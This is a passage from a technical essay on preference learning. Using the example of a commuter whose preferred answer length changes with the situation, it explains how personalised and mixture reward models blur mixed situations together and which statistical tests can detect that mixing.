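If everyone were like the commuter and voted equally often in both situations, every user vector would be (0, 0.30). A developer who compared the personalised model with a single shared one would find them equally accurate and might conclude that people agree about length.

Eldagla and colleagues built a method that makes this comparison explicit. Reward Basis Decomposition splits each user's weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal deviation:

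w_h = w̄ + δ_h.

The method was applied to PRISM and to Community Alignment, the five-country dataset that Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected. On Community Alignment, removing the personal deviations by setting every δ_h to zero changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. On both datasets, a reward direction fitted to one user predicted that user's choices no better than a direction fitted to someone else.

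The method can find personal differences when they are large enough. In one test on 60 simulated users with planted tastes, a user's own direction predicted about 91% of choices, compared with 52% for a direction shared by everyone. When Eldagla and colleagues added an artificial preference to PRISM's response embeddings, with two groups of users wanting opposite things, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. Too little data per person is also unlikely to explain the lack of gain on Community Alignment, where even users with at least 250 comparisons showed none.

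They also found that predicting choices in Community Alignment from word count was right only 50.8% of the time. A population of commuters would produce the same two results, with length failing to predict choices and personal vectors adding nothing. If instead half the people always wanted long answers and half always wanted short ones, length would still not predict choices in the pooled data, but personal vectors should help.

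Other explanations fit the null result at least as well. Perhaps few annotators cared about length, or they wanted more detail for some prompts than for others. Eldagla and colleagues caution that weaker individual preferences, or ones the model represents differently, could still exist. Situational mixing would also have to be similar across annotators to leave no personal differences, and people doing paid annotation probably move between fewer situations than ordinary users do. The null result is compatible with within-person mixing but isn't evidence for it.

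A theoretical result suggests another problem if user vectors do coincide. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) studies when a system that shares features across users can learn as efficiently as theory allows. The users' vectors must together cover every direction in the feature space that could change which response is best. If they do, a simple learner's total loss from imperfect recommendations stays bounded over time. Otherwise, total loss keeps growing for every learner in a broad class.

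Kang assumes one fixed vector per user, so the theorem doesn't directly cover changing situations. But its reasoning suggests that a model trained on a population of commuters may never learn the length feature, which matters most. All their fitted vectors give length a weight of zero, so an error in that feature doesn't affect the training loss and goes uncorrected. With a separate vector for each situation, the commuter's length weights of −1.5 and 1.5 would supply the missing variation, even if the commuter were the only user.

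### Test-time training

Another way to personalise a reward model is to put the user's past comparisons in its prompt. Wang and colleagues tested whether such models use the information about which response the user chose. They swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in past comparisons, which reversed the correct prediction for a new pair. The models changed their predictions only 14% of the time, which suggests they relied mostly on other features of the examples.

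Wang and colleagues' alternative is test-time training, which changes some of the model's own weights as it reads the user's history. For each past comparison, let k⁺ and k⁻ be the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected responses, each of which also reflects the prompt. Starting from shared weights W₀, the personalised weights are

W_h = W₀ + η v Σ_i (k_i⁺ − k_i⁻)ᵀ,

where η is a step size and v is a direction associated with high reward. The change raises the scores of answers that resemble past winners and lowers the scores of those that resemble past losers. Predictions now followed the swapped labels 78% of the time. Accuracy with two simulated users was about 75%, compared with 53% for past comparisons in the prompt.

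The greater sensitivity to labels doesn't help with a mixed history, because the sum gives every past comparison the same weight. If the commuter picks the short answer over the long one on the train and the reverse at the desk, the two updates cancel exactly. Over a long history split equally between the train and the desk, only a small push towards medium answers remains, as with the linear user vector. Wang and colleagues tested simulated users with fixed preferences, for whom this cancellation was not a problem.

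A model that tracks its own uncertainty might be expected to notice the conflict. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* represents each user as a Gaussian distribution, and its motivating example says that a user whose choices spread across several styles should have a more uncertain estimate. Each choice i contributes a Gaussian with variance σ_i², and the variance of the combined estimate is

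σ_h² = 1 / Σ_i (1 / σ_i²).

This formula doesn't include the distances between the individual means, so the variance shrinks with every new choice, whether or not the choices agree. Suppose 50 commute choices each give a mean of −1, 50 desk choices each give a mean of +1, and all have a variance of 1. The combined estimate is 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the estimate is narrow around a position that none of the choices supports. A separate part of the method makes predictions more cautious when a user's weights are spread over several reward functions, but it divides the score difference by a positive number, which can't change which answer scores higher.

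### Persistent annotator identity

These methods assume that whatever shaped a person's past choices will also shape the next one. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) makes this assumption by giving each type of person an intrinsic reward function over prompts and responses. In *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) call it persistent annotator identity, meaning that hidden context carries over from one of a person's choices to the next.

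They introduce the term to criticise models that estimate a separate distribution of scores for each output. Suppose each of two outcomes pleases half of the population. If the same half likes both, a plan that includes both outcomes is unfair to the other half, but if each half likes a different outcome, everyone gets something. The separate distributions are the same in both cases. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues say this isn't an issue when a language model gives a single response. That is reasonable for estimating how risky one response is, but personalising even a single response requires a user's earlier choices to help predict the next one.

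Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues' method, Pareto-optimal preference learning (POPL), searches for a set of reward functions, or of policies trained directly from the choices, one for each group of like-minded annotators. It starts with random candidates and goes through the recorded comparisons in random order. At each comparison, it discards the candidates that rank the pair wrongly, unless all of them do, and it stops when one candidate is left or the comparisons run out. Repeating this with new orders produces a varied set, which the method then perturbs and filters again. They prove that without noise, the best policy for each group is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative satisfies all the same comparisons and more.

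The assumption that the hidden context persists fails for the commuter, because that context lasts only for a journey or a working session, while the rater ID lasts much longer.

POPL doesn't need rater IDs during training, so it could find separate reward functions for the train and the desk, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will find only those. Suppose the commuter always picks the better answer and the log contains every pair once from each situation. The commuter's two choices on each pair are opposite, so every strict ranking of the three answers satisfies exactly three of the six comparisons, and all six possible rankings are Pareto-optimal. By symmetry, the random filtering selects each ranking equally often, so two-thirds of the selections match neither situation. Knowing which choices came from the same situation would rule out those four rankings. Even with the right two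 functions, a developer who permanently assigned each user one function would still serve the commuter badly in one of the two places.

### What the prompt and recent choices can recover

The best defence of per-user models is that a fixed user vector can still represent preferences that change with the prompt. The shared features depend on both the prompt and the answer, so one vector can favour short answers to factual questions and long answers to research questions. Bose and colleagues show that PAL-B, an earlier model in which each user's ideal point moves with the prompt, is a special case of their weighted sum. Test-time training has a similar property, because the internal representations include the prompt. Wang and colleagues prove that a new answer's score moves in the right direction if the answer closely matches one past response and the effects of the other past responses cancel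 out.

*EXACT* (2026), which steers a language model as it writes, uses the prompt more directly. It records the attributes a user preferred for each past prompt, then applies those from the past prompt most similar to the new one. The motivation is that a user's preferences can be nearly opposite for two prompts on different topics. This works well when the topic changes, but the commuter asks the same question on the train and at the desk. The closest past prompt is then an exact match from either place, and the method has no way to determine which place applies.

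How much a prompt helps depends on how strongly it indicates the situation. Suppose that when the commuter types in a certain style, there is an 80% chance they are on the train. For prompts in that style, the fitted model ranks the short answer first, which gives an average utility of 2.4 instead of the medium answer's 2. If the opposite style indicates the desk with the same probability, accuracy in predicting choices rises from 55% to 71%, compared with 85.5% when the situation is known. If the first style indicated the train with only 60% probability, the fitted model would still rank the medium answer first, because the short answer overtakes it only at about 65%.

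*UXBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of personalised dialogue, also found that user profiles become less valuable as the conversation becomes more informative. Even an evaluator with access to the user's true profile preferred the response written without the profile in 54.8% of comparisons. However, most of the assistants tested wrote shorter responses when they had a profile, and those that shortened them more did worse, so response length may explain part of the result.

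Recent choices can identify a situation that the prompt doesn't reveal, so a single choice from the commuter's current journey is more useful here than a thousand from the whole log. If the commuter has just picked the short answer over the long one, there is a 95% chance that they are on the train. Even the least informative choice, such as medium over long, raises the probability of one situation to 77%, which is enough to change which answer is best.

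To avoid the mixing, developers would have to change how they use the history. VPL's training draws past choices from anywhere in a user's record, so the encoder learns whatever those choices have in common. If a developer instead drew them from the same session as the choice to be predicted, the same architecture could learn a vector for the current situation. Recording the reasons for a user's choices separately for each conversation could also help. For example, one of the comparison methods in *P-GenRM* (2026) gives a language model the user's past choices along with scores for what mattered in each conversation.

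A session vector is estimated from less data than a lifetime one. Barreto and colleagues show good adaptation from about 30 comparisons, but few people are likely to make that many in one sitting. A developer could keep a long-term vector for each person and estimate only the current departure from it, much as economists separate usual tastes from passing ones. This works only if the departure lasts for more than one choice and the session already includes a choice to learn from. Most votes in LMArena's 2025 release were the first in their session, and for those a model would have only the prompt and whatever the user's choices in earlier sessions had in common.

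## How to detect mixed situations in preference data

The commuter's pooled log looks like the log of someone who slightly prefers medium answers and otherwise hardly cares about length. Fitting a separate model to each user doesn't distinguish the two either, so a developer who suspects mixing has to test for it. How much the test can show depends on what the log records besides the winner of each comparison.

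### Score distributions from pooled choices

If a log contains only prompts, answers and winners, the choices on a single pair of answers can't show whether situations are mixed. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) describe such choices with three quantities: the overall lean towards one answer, the variation in that lean between hidden types of annotator, and the share of cases in which an annotator has no strict preference but has to pick an answer anyway. They prove that an anonymous log determines only the overall lean. An even split could come from people who choose at random, from two groups with firm, opposite views, or from people who find the answers equally good. The paper defines the types as types of annotator, but this part of the proof also covers one person whose type changes with the situation. Similarly, *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust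 Preference Modeling* reports that a model can't infer a new person's reward function from examples of their binary choices alone, even with unlimited data.

A test on pooled choices therefore has to combine evidence from many answers and make assumptions about how their scores vary. Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced distributional preference learning (DPL), in which the reward model gives each answer a distribution of scores instead of a single score. An answer whose value depends on the hidden context should get a wide distribution, however much data the developer collects.

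The method has two variants. The mean-and-variance variant gives answer a a normal distribution with mean μ(a) and standard deviation s(a). When a person chooses a over b, the loss is

−log Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The categorical variant spreads each answer's probability over a fixed set of evenly spaced scores (ten in the experiments). If p_i(a) is the probability that answer a has the i-th score, the loss is

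−log Σ_i Σ_j p_i(a) p_j(b) w_ij,

where w_ij is 1 if the i-th score is higher than the j-th, ½ if they are equal and 0 if it is lower. In both variants, the loss is the negative logarithm of the chance that a score drawn at random for a beats one drawn independently for b.

To summarise a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate

r² = Var[μ(a)] / (Var[μ(a)] + E[s(a)²]),

with the variance and the average taken over answers. The remainder, 1 − r², is meant to be the share of variation in utility that comes from hidden context. They tested the measure on HH-RLHF's helpfulness and harmlessness labels.

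| Training labels | r², mean-and-variance | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

The combined data have the lowest r² in both columns, as the method predicts, but an r² value is hard to interpret on its own. The same helpfulness labels give 0.89 or 0.63 depending on the variant, and with the categorical model the drop from harmlessness to the combined data (0.12) is barely larger than the difference between the two single-criterion sets (0.10). The comparison is informative because the researchers could separate the labels by criterion. A developer who has only the commuter's log has no single-situation data to compare it with. The distributions can still be useful when a developer can't tell whether the data mix situations. In the same study, ranking replies by the low end of their distributions made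 the combined models less likely to favour harmful replies, with little loss of helpfulness.

DPL also can't distinguish a changing preference from random choice. If the three answer lengths have equal variances, the commuter's pooled log gives an r² of about 0.02, compared with about 0.5 for the choices made on the train alone. But the person with a slight, steady preference for medium answers would produce the same log, and therefore the same r².

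The method also cannot identify which answers depend on the situation. The medium answer's utility actually stays constant, while the utilities of the short and long answers vary widely. But three models fit the log exactly: one in which all three utilities have equal variance, one in which only the short and long answers' utilities vary, and one in which only the medium answer's utility varies.

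### What anchor labels add

In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove a more general limit on mean-and-variance models. Adding the same constant to every mean leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, and so does multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number. Comparisons therefore can't determine the level of the scores or the size of the variances. Neither change affects r², because it is a ratio, but a developer can't tell whether one answer's variance is large in absolute terms or compare it with a variance from a separately trained model.

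Their remedy is to add two yes-or-no labels to individual answers. Each label records whether the answer's utility reached a fixed threshold, τ₁ or the higher τ₂. Let q₁ and q₂ be the chances that an answer reaches them, and let z₁ and z₂ be the points at which Φ equals q₁ and q₂. Then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + s·z₁.

Suppose the thresholds are 1 and 3. An answer that reaches the lower threshold 84% of the time and the higher one 16% of the time has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. An answer that reaches the lower threshold 60% of the time and the higher one 40% of the time has the same mean but a standard deviation of about 4.

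Even a single threshold would help detect the commuter's mixed situations. If the developer asked at random moments whether an answer was good enough to use, a commuter who needs a utility of at least 1 would accept the medium answer every time and the short one half of the time. Someone with steady, weak preferences about length would accept the two answers at much more similar rates.

Fang and colleagues generated their anchor labels with an existing reward model or a language-model judge, rather than collecting them from the people who made the choices. They tested the method on four datasets in which annotators disagreed. With one small Llama model trained on the MultiPref dataset, the anchors raised accuracy on a standard reward-model benchmark from 73.2% to between 78.4% and 82.1%. Some of this gain may come from extra information about quality rather than better variance estimates,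 since the models without anchors didn't receive the judges' labels. In a simulation, the method did recover the true means and variances. For one person's situations, that person would have to provide the labels at different moments, because an outside judge doesn't know how the person's view changes.

### Finding pairs that divide people

Other work tries to predict which pairs of answers will divide annotators. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied two datasets with several annotators per pair and found that preferences diverged in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They examined samples of these pairs by hand, allowing more than one cause for each. Differences in verbosity contributed to 38% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, and errors in the answers contributed to 14% and 24%, respectively.

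They then tested whether reward models could identify the pairs with strong disagreement. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen pair with strong disagreement gets a higher divisiveness score than a randomly chosen one with agreement. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, trained on all labels | 0.438 | 0.489 |
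| Mean-and-variance, DPL loss | 0.549 | 0.573 |
| Mean-and-variance, revised loss | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Distribution over five-point ratings | – | 0.648 |

Treating a small score gap in the Bradley–Terry model as a sign of division did slightly worse than guessing. The revised loss uses the strength of each preference as well as its direction. It treats a score difference below 0.5 as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a clear one. These fixed cut-offs also set the scale that Fang and colleagues show is missing from plain comparisons.

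An AUROC of 0.65 is still weak, since the model would rate an agreed pair as more divisive than a divided one about a third of the time. The model also learned to detect disagreement between people, not changes in one person's preferences. One person's preference about length could plausibly change too, so pairs that divide a crowd may be good candidates for retesting one person. But Zhang and colleagues' experiment doesn't test whether that person's choices on those pairs would vary.

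### Adding up log-odds

As noted earlier, the log-odds of choices among three answers must add up if a single set of Bradley–Terry scores produced them. A developer whose log contains many comparisons of the same three answers can check this. If ℓ(a, b) = log(p(a, b) / p(b, a)) is the log-odds of choosing a over b, the discrepancy is

C = ℓ(short, medium) + ℓ(medium, long) − ℓ(short, long).

If 70% of the commuter's votes come from the train, C is 0.191 + 0.834 − 0.759 ≈ 0.27, so the mixed choices can't have come from one set of scores.

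With equal shares, however, C is zero and the check misses the mixing. The check works best for lopsided mixtures. C reaches 0.39 when 90% of the votes come from the train, but it returns to zero when all the votes come from one situation. Detection also takes a lot of data. If the train's share is 70%, a developer would need about 725 comparisons of each pair, all from one person and one question, for a 50% chance of detecting the discrepancy at the 5% significance level.

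In *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, Makur and Singh (2024) turn this idea into a formal test for any number of items. With n items and k comparisons of each pair, the smallest departure from the model that a test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nk), so adding either items or comparisons makes smaller departures detectable. They suggest using permutation testing, which reshuffles the data to set the threshold for a suspicious discrepancy.

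Rejecting the Bradley–Terry model doesn't show why it failed. Makur and Singh mention home advantage in sport, and the counterpart in preference data is a bias toward whichever answer appears on the left. Careless choices are another cause. Suppose the commuter is always on the train but picks at random one time in ten. C is then 0.28, almost the same as for the 70% mixture, although the situation never changes.

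### Choices made in the same session

The evidence becomes much stronger when the log shows which choices a person made together. Suppose the commuter compares the short answer with the medium one and with the long one in the same session. With equal shares, the chance that the short answer wins both comparisons, averaged over the train and the desk, is

½(0.73 × 0.95) + ½(0.12 × 0.05) = 35%.

In the pooled log, the short answer wins 42.5% of the time in one comparison and 50% in the other, so if the choices were independent it would win both only 21% of the time. The correlation between the two choices is 0.56. About 25 sessions containing both comparisons would give a roughly 80% chance of detecting this correlation. The test works with equal shares, where the log-odds check fails.

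People rarely answer the same question twice in a sitting, so a developer would need a feature that different questions share, such as answer length. For each comparison i, let e_i be 1 if the longer answer won and 0 if it lost, minus the reward model's predicted probability that the longer answer would win. The product e_i·e_j is positive when two choices depart from the predictions in the same direction. The developer averages this product over pairs of choices from the same session, then subtracts the average over pairs from different sessions of the same person. If the sessions reflect different situations, the result should be positive. For the commuter's choices between short and long answers, the first average is 0.20 and the second is zero.

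The developer subtracts the second average because a lasting preference for long answers would raise both averages. To check whether the difference could be due to chance, the developer can shuffle the session labels among each person's choices many times and count how often a difference at least as large appears.

This test needs both a session ID and a user ID. Without user IDs, as in LMArena's 2025 release, a correlation within sessions could mean only that some visitors like long answers and others don't. With LMSYS's 2023 release, a researcher could use the timestamps to reconstruct each user's approximate sessions.

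Some correlations within a session have nothing to do with what the person wants. Votes in one session often concern one topic, and if the reward model predicts badly for that topic, its errors will share a direction. A person may also click the left-hand answer for a whole session because they are bored. Repeating the test on sessions that change topic and randomising answer positions would help rule out these explanations.

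A developer can also create a very short session by asking the person to rank three answers at once. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) argues that comparisons of three answers can identify hidden differences in preference that binary comparisons don't. The paper is about differences between people, but the advantage is greater when the differences are within one person, because all parts of a ranking come from the same situation.

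Suppose the commuter fills each place in the ranking with probability proportional to e raised to the answer's utility, which is the usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model. The medium answer then comes last 11% of the time in either situation, compared with 25% for the steady person with the same pooled win rates. Rankings can therefore distinguish these two people even though pairwise comparisons can't.

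Several choices from one situation can reveal more than whether mixing is present. *Identifying Behavioral Types* (2026), a theoretical paper on choice, shows that data from several occasions also let an analyst identify how each hidden type randomises its choices. Recovering the separate reward functions is harder than detecting that there is more than one.

### Asking the same question again

Repeating a question ensures that both choices concern the same thing. If the commuter chooses between the medium and short answers once on the train and once at the desk, the two choices disagree 68% of the time. If both choices come from the same situation, they disagree 30% of the time on average (39% on the train and 21% at the desk). About 25 repeats of each kind would give a roughly 80% chance of detecting this difference.

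The 30% is necessary for the test because people whose choices are partly random sometimes reverse them even within one situation. Reversals across situations are therefore evidence of mixing only if they are more common than reversals within a single situation.

Saravanan and colleagues give an exact version of this comparison for differences between people. They show that if two annotators disagree more often than one annotator disagrees with themselves, the gap is half the variance in the annotators' leans. The same algebra extends to situations. Let m be a person's lean in one situation, meaning the chance of choosing the first answer minus the chance of choosing the second. Then

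D(different people) − D(same person) = ½ × the variance between people of their average m,

D(same person) − D(same session) = ½ × the average variance of m within a person,

where D is the rate of disagreement between two choices on the same question. D(same person) uses two occasions drawn at random and D(same session) uses two from one situation. For the commuter, two random occasions disagree 49% of the time, so the second difference is 19 percentage points.

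Without repeats in the same session, a researcher can calculate only the first difference, so mixing counts as noise. In a population of people who all resemble the commuter, two people disagree 49% of the time, and one person's choices on two random occasions differ just as often. Saravanan and colleagues propose that developers personalise when the variance between types is above a threshold and treat disagreement as noise when it is below. With the threshold of 0.15 from their simulations, a developer following this rule would treat the commuters' choices as noise. Repeats within a session would give a variance of 0.37, well above the threshold.

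They also recommend letting people decline to choose, to measure how often neither answer is better. This option is easy to add and helps distinguish indifference from mixed situations. Someone who doesn't care about length would often use it when comparing the short and long answers, but the commuter rarely would, because they have a strong preference in each situation.

The most relevant real data does not include the situation in which people made each choice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had participants compare chatbot answers to their own past queries, with one answer drawing on personal information about them. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). Agreement was 73.9% where the original preference was strong and 58.6% where it was slight.

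The sample is too small to establish the difference between strong and slight preferences, and the overall figure could have several causes. A person who picks their favourite of two answers 80% of the time would also agree with themselves 68% of the time, as would some people whose situation had changed. The researchers responded by training and testing their reward model only on strong preferences. This removes choices where people were nearly indifferent, but it wouldn't remove the mixing in the commuter's choices, because the commuter's preferences are strong in both places.

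Timing can also bias repeats. People are more likely to remember a choice from ten minutes ago than one from last week, and if they repeat it to be consistent, reversals within a session will be artificially rare. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used several precautions that a preference study could copy. Annotators rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale, then saw some pairs again after a substantial delay with the order reversed. They also rated pairs of identical responses as an attention check. Their ratings of repeated pairs moved by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. Similarity ratings probably depend less on the situation than preferences do, but the result shows that people can stay consistent despite a delay and a reversed order.

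Repeating one question many times isn't practical. Saravanan and colleagues' formulas require about 6,800 repeated pairs and 27,000 ordinary choices to guarantee the right decision about a single question with 95% probability and a margin of 0.15. These bounds are conservative (their simulations used at most 64 repeats and 512 ordinary choices per question), but a developer studying one person would still do better to repeat each of many questions once and average the results.

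### Comparing labelled situations

If the person or their device records the situation, the developer can test directly whether preferences learned in one situation hold in another. Measuring a pooled model's accuracy separately in each situation can be misleading. The table shows the percentage of the commuter's choices that each model predicts correctly when every pair is equally common.

| Training data | Accuracy on the train | Accuracy at the desk |
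|---|---|---|
| Train only | 85.5% | 14.5% |
| Desk only | 14.5% | 85.5% |
| Equal shares | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| Four desk votes for every train vote | 14.5% | 85.5% |

Training a reward model on one situation and testing it on the other exposes the mixing, whatever each situation's share of the data. Comparing the pooled model's accuracy by situation can't detect the mixing when the shares are equal, because the model is then equally inaccurate in both situations.

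Cross-testing also helps separate different preferences from different amounts of noise. Suppose the person wants the same answers everywhere but taps carelessly on the train. Every model will then be less accurate on the train choices, but with enough data, a model trained on desk choices will predict them as well as a model trained on train choices. The comparison should therefore be between two models tested on the same choices, not between one model's results in two places. The models should have equal amounts of training data, and the questions should be similar, because a model trained on requests for code may fail on letters even if the person's tastes are constant.

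Siththaranjan and colleagues report a comparison of this kind, but between labelling criteria rather than situations. Reward models trained on helpfulness labels predicted 72.6% of held-out helpfulness choices, while those trained on harmlessness labels predicted 49.5%, no better than chance. Models trained on both predicted 68.2%. Someone who saw only the last figure might miss the damage that pooling the labels did on the jailbreak prompts.

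Outsiders may be able to supply the labels if the log records the circumstances. For *PairPref*, two annotators judged whether a stored preference applied in each of 400 written situations, and they agreed on 99.25% of them. One annotator accepted all 200 pairs of situations as properly controlled, and the other accepted 199. But these situations were written to be clear. A log entry that contains only a question and two answers gives an outsider much less information, and the person's own report at the time is likely to be more reliable.

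### A practical order of tests

A developer should begin with people who have contributed many choices and analyse each person's choices separately before combining the results. Otherwise, disagreement between people can produce most of the same patterns. The session test should come first because it may need no new data. If it finds a correlation, or if the log has no usable sessions, the developer should next repeat a few dozen questions, some within a session and some across days, and ask the person each time where they are and what the answer is for. Those reports then serve as the labels for cross-testing.

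Distributional models are more useful for choosing which questions to repeat than for deciding whether situations are mixed. The log-odds check is worth running only when someone has compared the same few answers hundreds of times. Each result has possible explanations other than mixed situations.

| Result | Random error | Lasting change in taste | Disagreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
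| Low r² or wide score distributions | Possible | Possible | Possible if the data are pooled across people |
| Log-odds that don't add up | Possible if errors don't follow the logistic curve | Possible | Possible if the data are pooled across people |
| Correlated choices within a session | Possible if a careless habit lasts all session | Possible if sessions are far apart | Possible without user IDs |
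| More reversals across sessions than within them | Unlikely, though memory can have the same effect | Possible | Excluded |
| Poor prediction from one situation to another | Unlikely with enough data | Possible if the situations come from different periods | Possible if different people supplied them |

Timestamps are the best way to rule out a lasting change in a person's tastes, which most of these tests cannot exclude. If the person's tastes are drifting, their choices should agree less the further apart in time they are, whatever the time of day. If the person is instead choosing sometimes on a train and sometimes at a desk, their choices on a Monday morning should resemble those from the next Monday morning more than those from the same afternoon.

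A negative result is harder to interpret. The session test can't detect situations that change from one choice to the next, and a test based on length will miss someone who wants formal answers at work and casual ones at home. With only a handful of choices from each person, it may also miss a correlation as strong as the commuter's.

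## Mixture reward models that separate situations without labels

A developer who finds signs of mixed situations usually has no record of which situation each choice came from. A mixture reward model is designed to infer this from the choices themselves. It contains several reward functions, called components, each with a weight for its share of the data. For the commuter, one component should learn the preferences on the train and the other those at the desk, without labels for either. Researchers have mostly built these models for groups of people, but the mathematics requires only that each choice come from one of a few reward functions.

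### Guessing, refitting and repeating

Suppose the log shows which choices belong to the same session, and the situation never changes within a session. If a_i is the chosen output in choice i and b_i the rejected one, the probability of all the choices in session j is

P(session j) = Σ_k w_k Π_i σ(r_k(x_i, a_i) − r_k(x_i, b_i)),

where w_k is the share of sessions in which component k applies, r_k is its reward function, and the product runs over the choices in the session. This is the mixture likelihood. If the developer knew which component applied to each session, fitting the reward functions would be easy. If the developer knew the reward functions, finding the probable component for each session would be easy too. Expectation-maximisation (EM) starts from a rough guess and alternates between the two problems.

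The first step calculates the probability that component k produced session j:

q_jk = w_k Π_i σ(r_k(x_i, a_i) − r_k(x_i, b_i)) / P(session j).

The second step refits each component k's reward function to all the choices with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, weighting the choices in session j by q_jk. It also sets w_k to the average of q_jk over sessions. The two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

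The commuter's known utilities show how much the first step can infer. If the commute and the desk have equal shares, one choice of short over medium implies an 86% probability of the commute, because the commuter makes that choice 73% of the time on the train and 12% at the desk. If the commuter chooses short over medium, short over long and medium over long in one session, the choices favour the commute by factors of about 6.1, 20.1 and 3.3. Multiplying these gives odds of about 403 to 1, or a probability of 99.8%.

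EM has to reach this point without being given the utilities. Suppose there are unlimited sessions, half from each situation, with each session containing all three comparisons. The first component starts with a mild preference for short answers, and the second starts with an equally mild preference for long ones.

| Round | First component's scores (short, medium, long) | Probability that it produced the session above |
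|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 0.5, 0 | 88% |
| After one refit | 1.7, 1.2, 0 | 97% |
| After two refits | 2.5, 1.7, 0 | 99.3% |
| True utilities on the train | 3, 2, 0 | 99.8% |

Each refit makes the components more distinct, which makes the next round of guesses more confident. No round can make the recorded choices less probable, but EM can stop at a local optimum rather than the best solution, so developers usually try several starting points. The components must also differ at the start, because if they are identical, every session is equally probable under each and refitting leaves them identical.

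### Why the session is the right unit

The formula assumes that everything inside the product shares one component. Many methods for groups of people put a person's whole history there, which assumes that the person has only one reward function. This is wrong for the commuter, yet the model assigns nearly all the probability to one component. Suppose the commuter has compared short and long answers ten times, choosing the long one eight times at the desk and the short one twice on the train. With the true reward functions as components, the odds that the desk component produced all ten choices are about 66 million to 1. The model treats the two choices on the train as errors. If it can also refit the components, it will fit the choices better by giving this person the same blended scores as a per-user model.

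*Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) rejects grouping by person for this reason. Its example is a usually timid driver who drives more aggressively when in a hurry.

At the other extreme, a developer could let the component change with every choice. This is accurate, since any two of the commuter's choices might come from different places, but it ignores the evidence that neighbouring choices provide about each other. Assigning one component to each session uses that evidence and still lets the component change between sessions.

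The method then depends on where sessions begin and end. If the commuter starts on the train and continues at the desk, one session contains two situations, and EM has to assign both to the same component. Cutting the log into shorter sessions avoids this but leaves less evidence in each. More than half of the sessions in LMArena's 2025 release must contain only one vote, because so many of the votes are the first in their session.

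### What unlinked choices can't determine

A model is identifiable if different settings of its parameters always predict different data. Otherwise, two settings can fit equally well however much data the developer collects. *Learning Mixtures of Random Utility Models with Features from Incomplete Preferences* (Zhao, Liu and Xia, 2020) illustrates this with a car manufacturer that models how income affects buyers' choices. Two sets of weights predict exactly the same choices, but the weight that links income to a car's price is positive in one and negative in the other. The manufacturer could use either set to predict sales, but could not learn from them whether richer customers prefer more expensive cars.

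The commuter's log has this problem when it doesn't record sessions. Starting from the same point as before, EM on separate choices converges to scores of 1, 0.82 and 0 for the first component and the reverse for the second. These scores reproduce every pooled win rate exactly, but they put the person's preference between short and long answers at a third of its true strength.

EM leaves the gap between the short and long answers at its starting value. The first component starts with the short answer one point ahead, so EM assigns that component 73% of the choices for the short answer and 27% of the choices for the long one. The log contains equal numbers of each, so the short answer wins 73% of the time in the refit, which again gives it a one-point lead. A starting gap of two points would also stay the same.

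At least three kinds of person therefore produce the same pairwise log, and only linked choices or larger menus distinguish them.

| Scores for short, medium and long | Medium beats short | Short beats long | Short wins both its comparisons in a session | Medium is first choice among all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.30, 0 everywhere | 57.5% | 50% | 21% | 40% |
| 1, 0.82, 0 on the train, reversed at the desk | 57.5% | 50% | 24% | 38% |
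| 3, 2, 0 on the train, reversed at the desk | 57.5% | 50% | 35% | 26% |

Part of the difficulty is that there can be more unknowns than observations. Three outputs give three pairwise win rates, but a two-component mixture has five unknowns (two score differences per component and one weight). With five outputs there are ten win rates and nine unknowns, so the count no longer rules out a unique answer, but it doesn't guarantee one. Many standard methods minimise an average loss over separate comparisons, and Shirali and colleagues prove that no such method can in general estimate how much a reward gap varies across hidden users. Assuming a small, fixed number of components can avoid this limit, because it excludes most of the alternatives that would fit the data equally well.

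In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) simulated two annotators, one who likes iced coffee and one who likes hot coffee, and pooled their choices between cups at many temperatures. A single model learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither annotator likes. A two-part mixture recovered both sets of preferences without annotator IDs, after the researchers added a little random noise so that the two parts started out different.

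The same approach failed when Dumoulin and colleagues tried it with a language model and two simulated annotators, one trained on short sentences and one on long ones. The single model produced medium-length sentences much more often than either annotator's own model did. The coffee data cover one dimension thoroughly, whereas a preference dataset contains a tiny fraction of all possible sentences. The researchers call discovering such clusters an open problem.

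Linking three choices is enough to remove the ambiguity for the commuter. A session with all three comparisons has eight possible outcomes, so there are seven independent frequencies. There are also seven unknowns, made up of three win rates in each of the two situations and the frequency of one situation. *Identifying Behavioral Types* proves a general result of this kind for three choice occasions, apart from exceptional cases.

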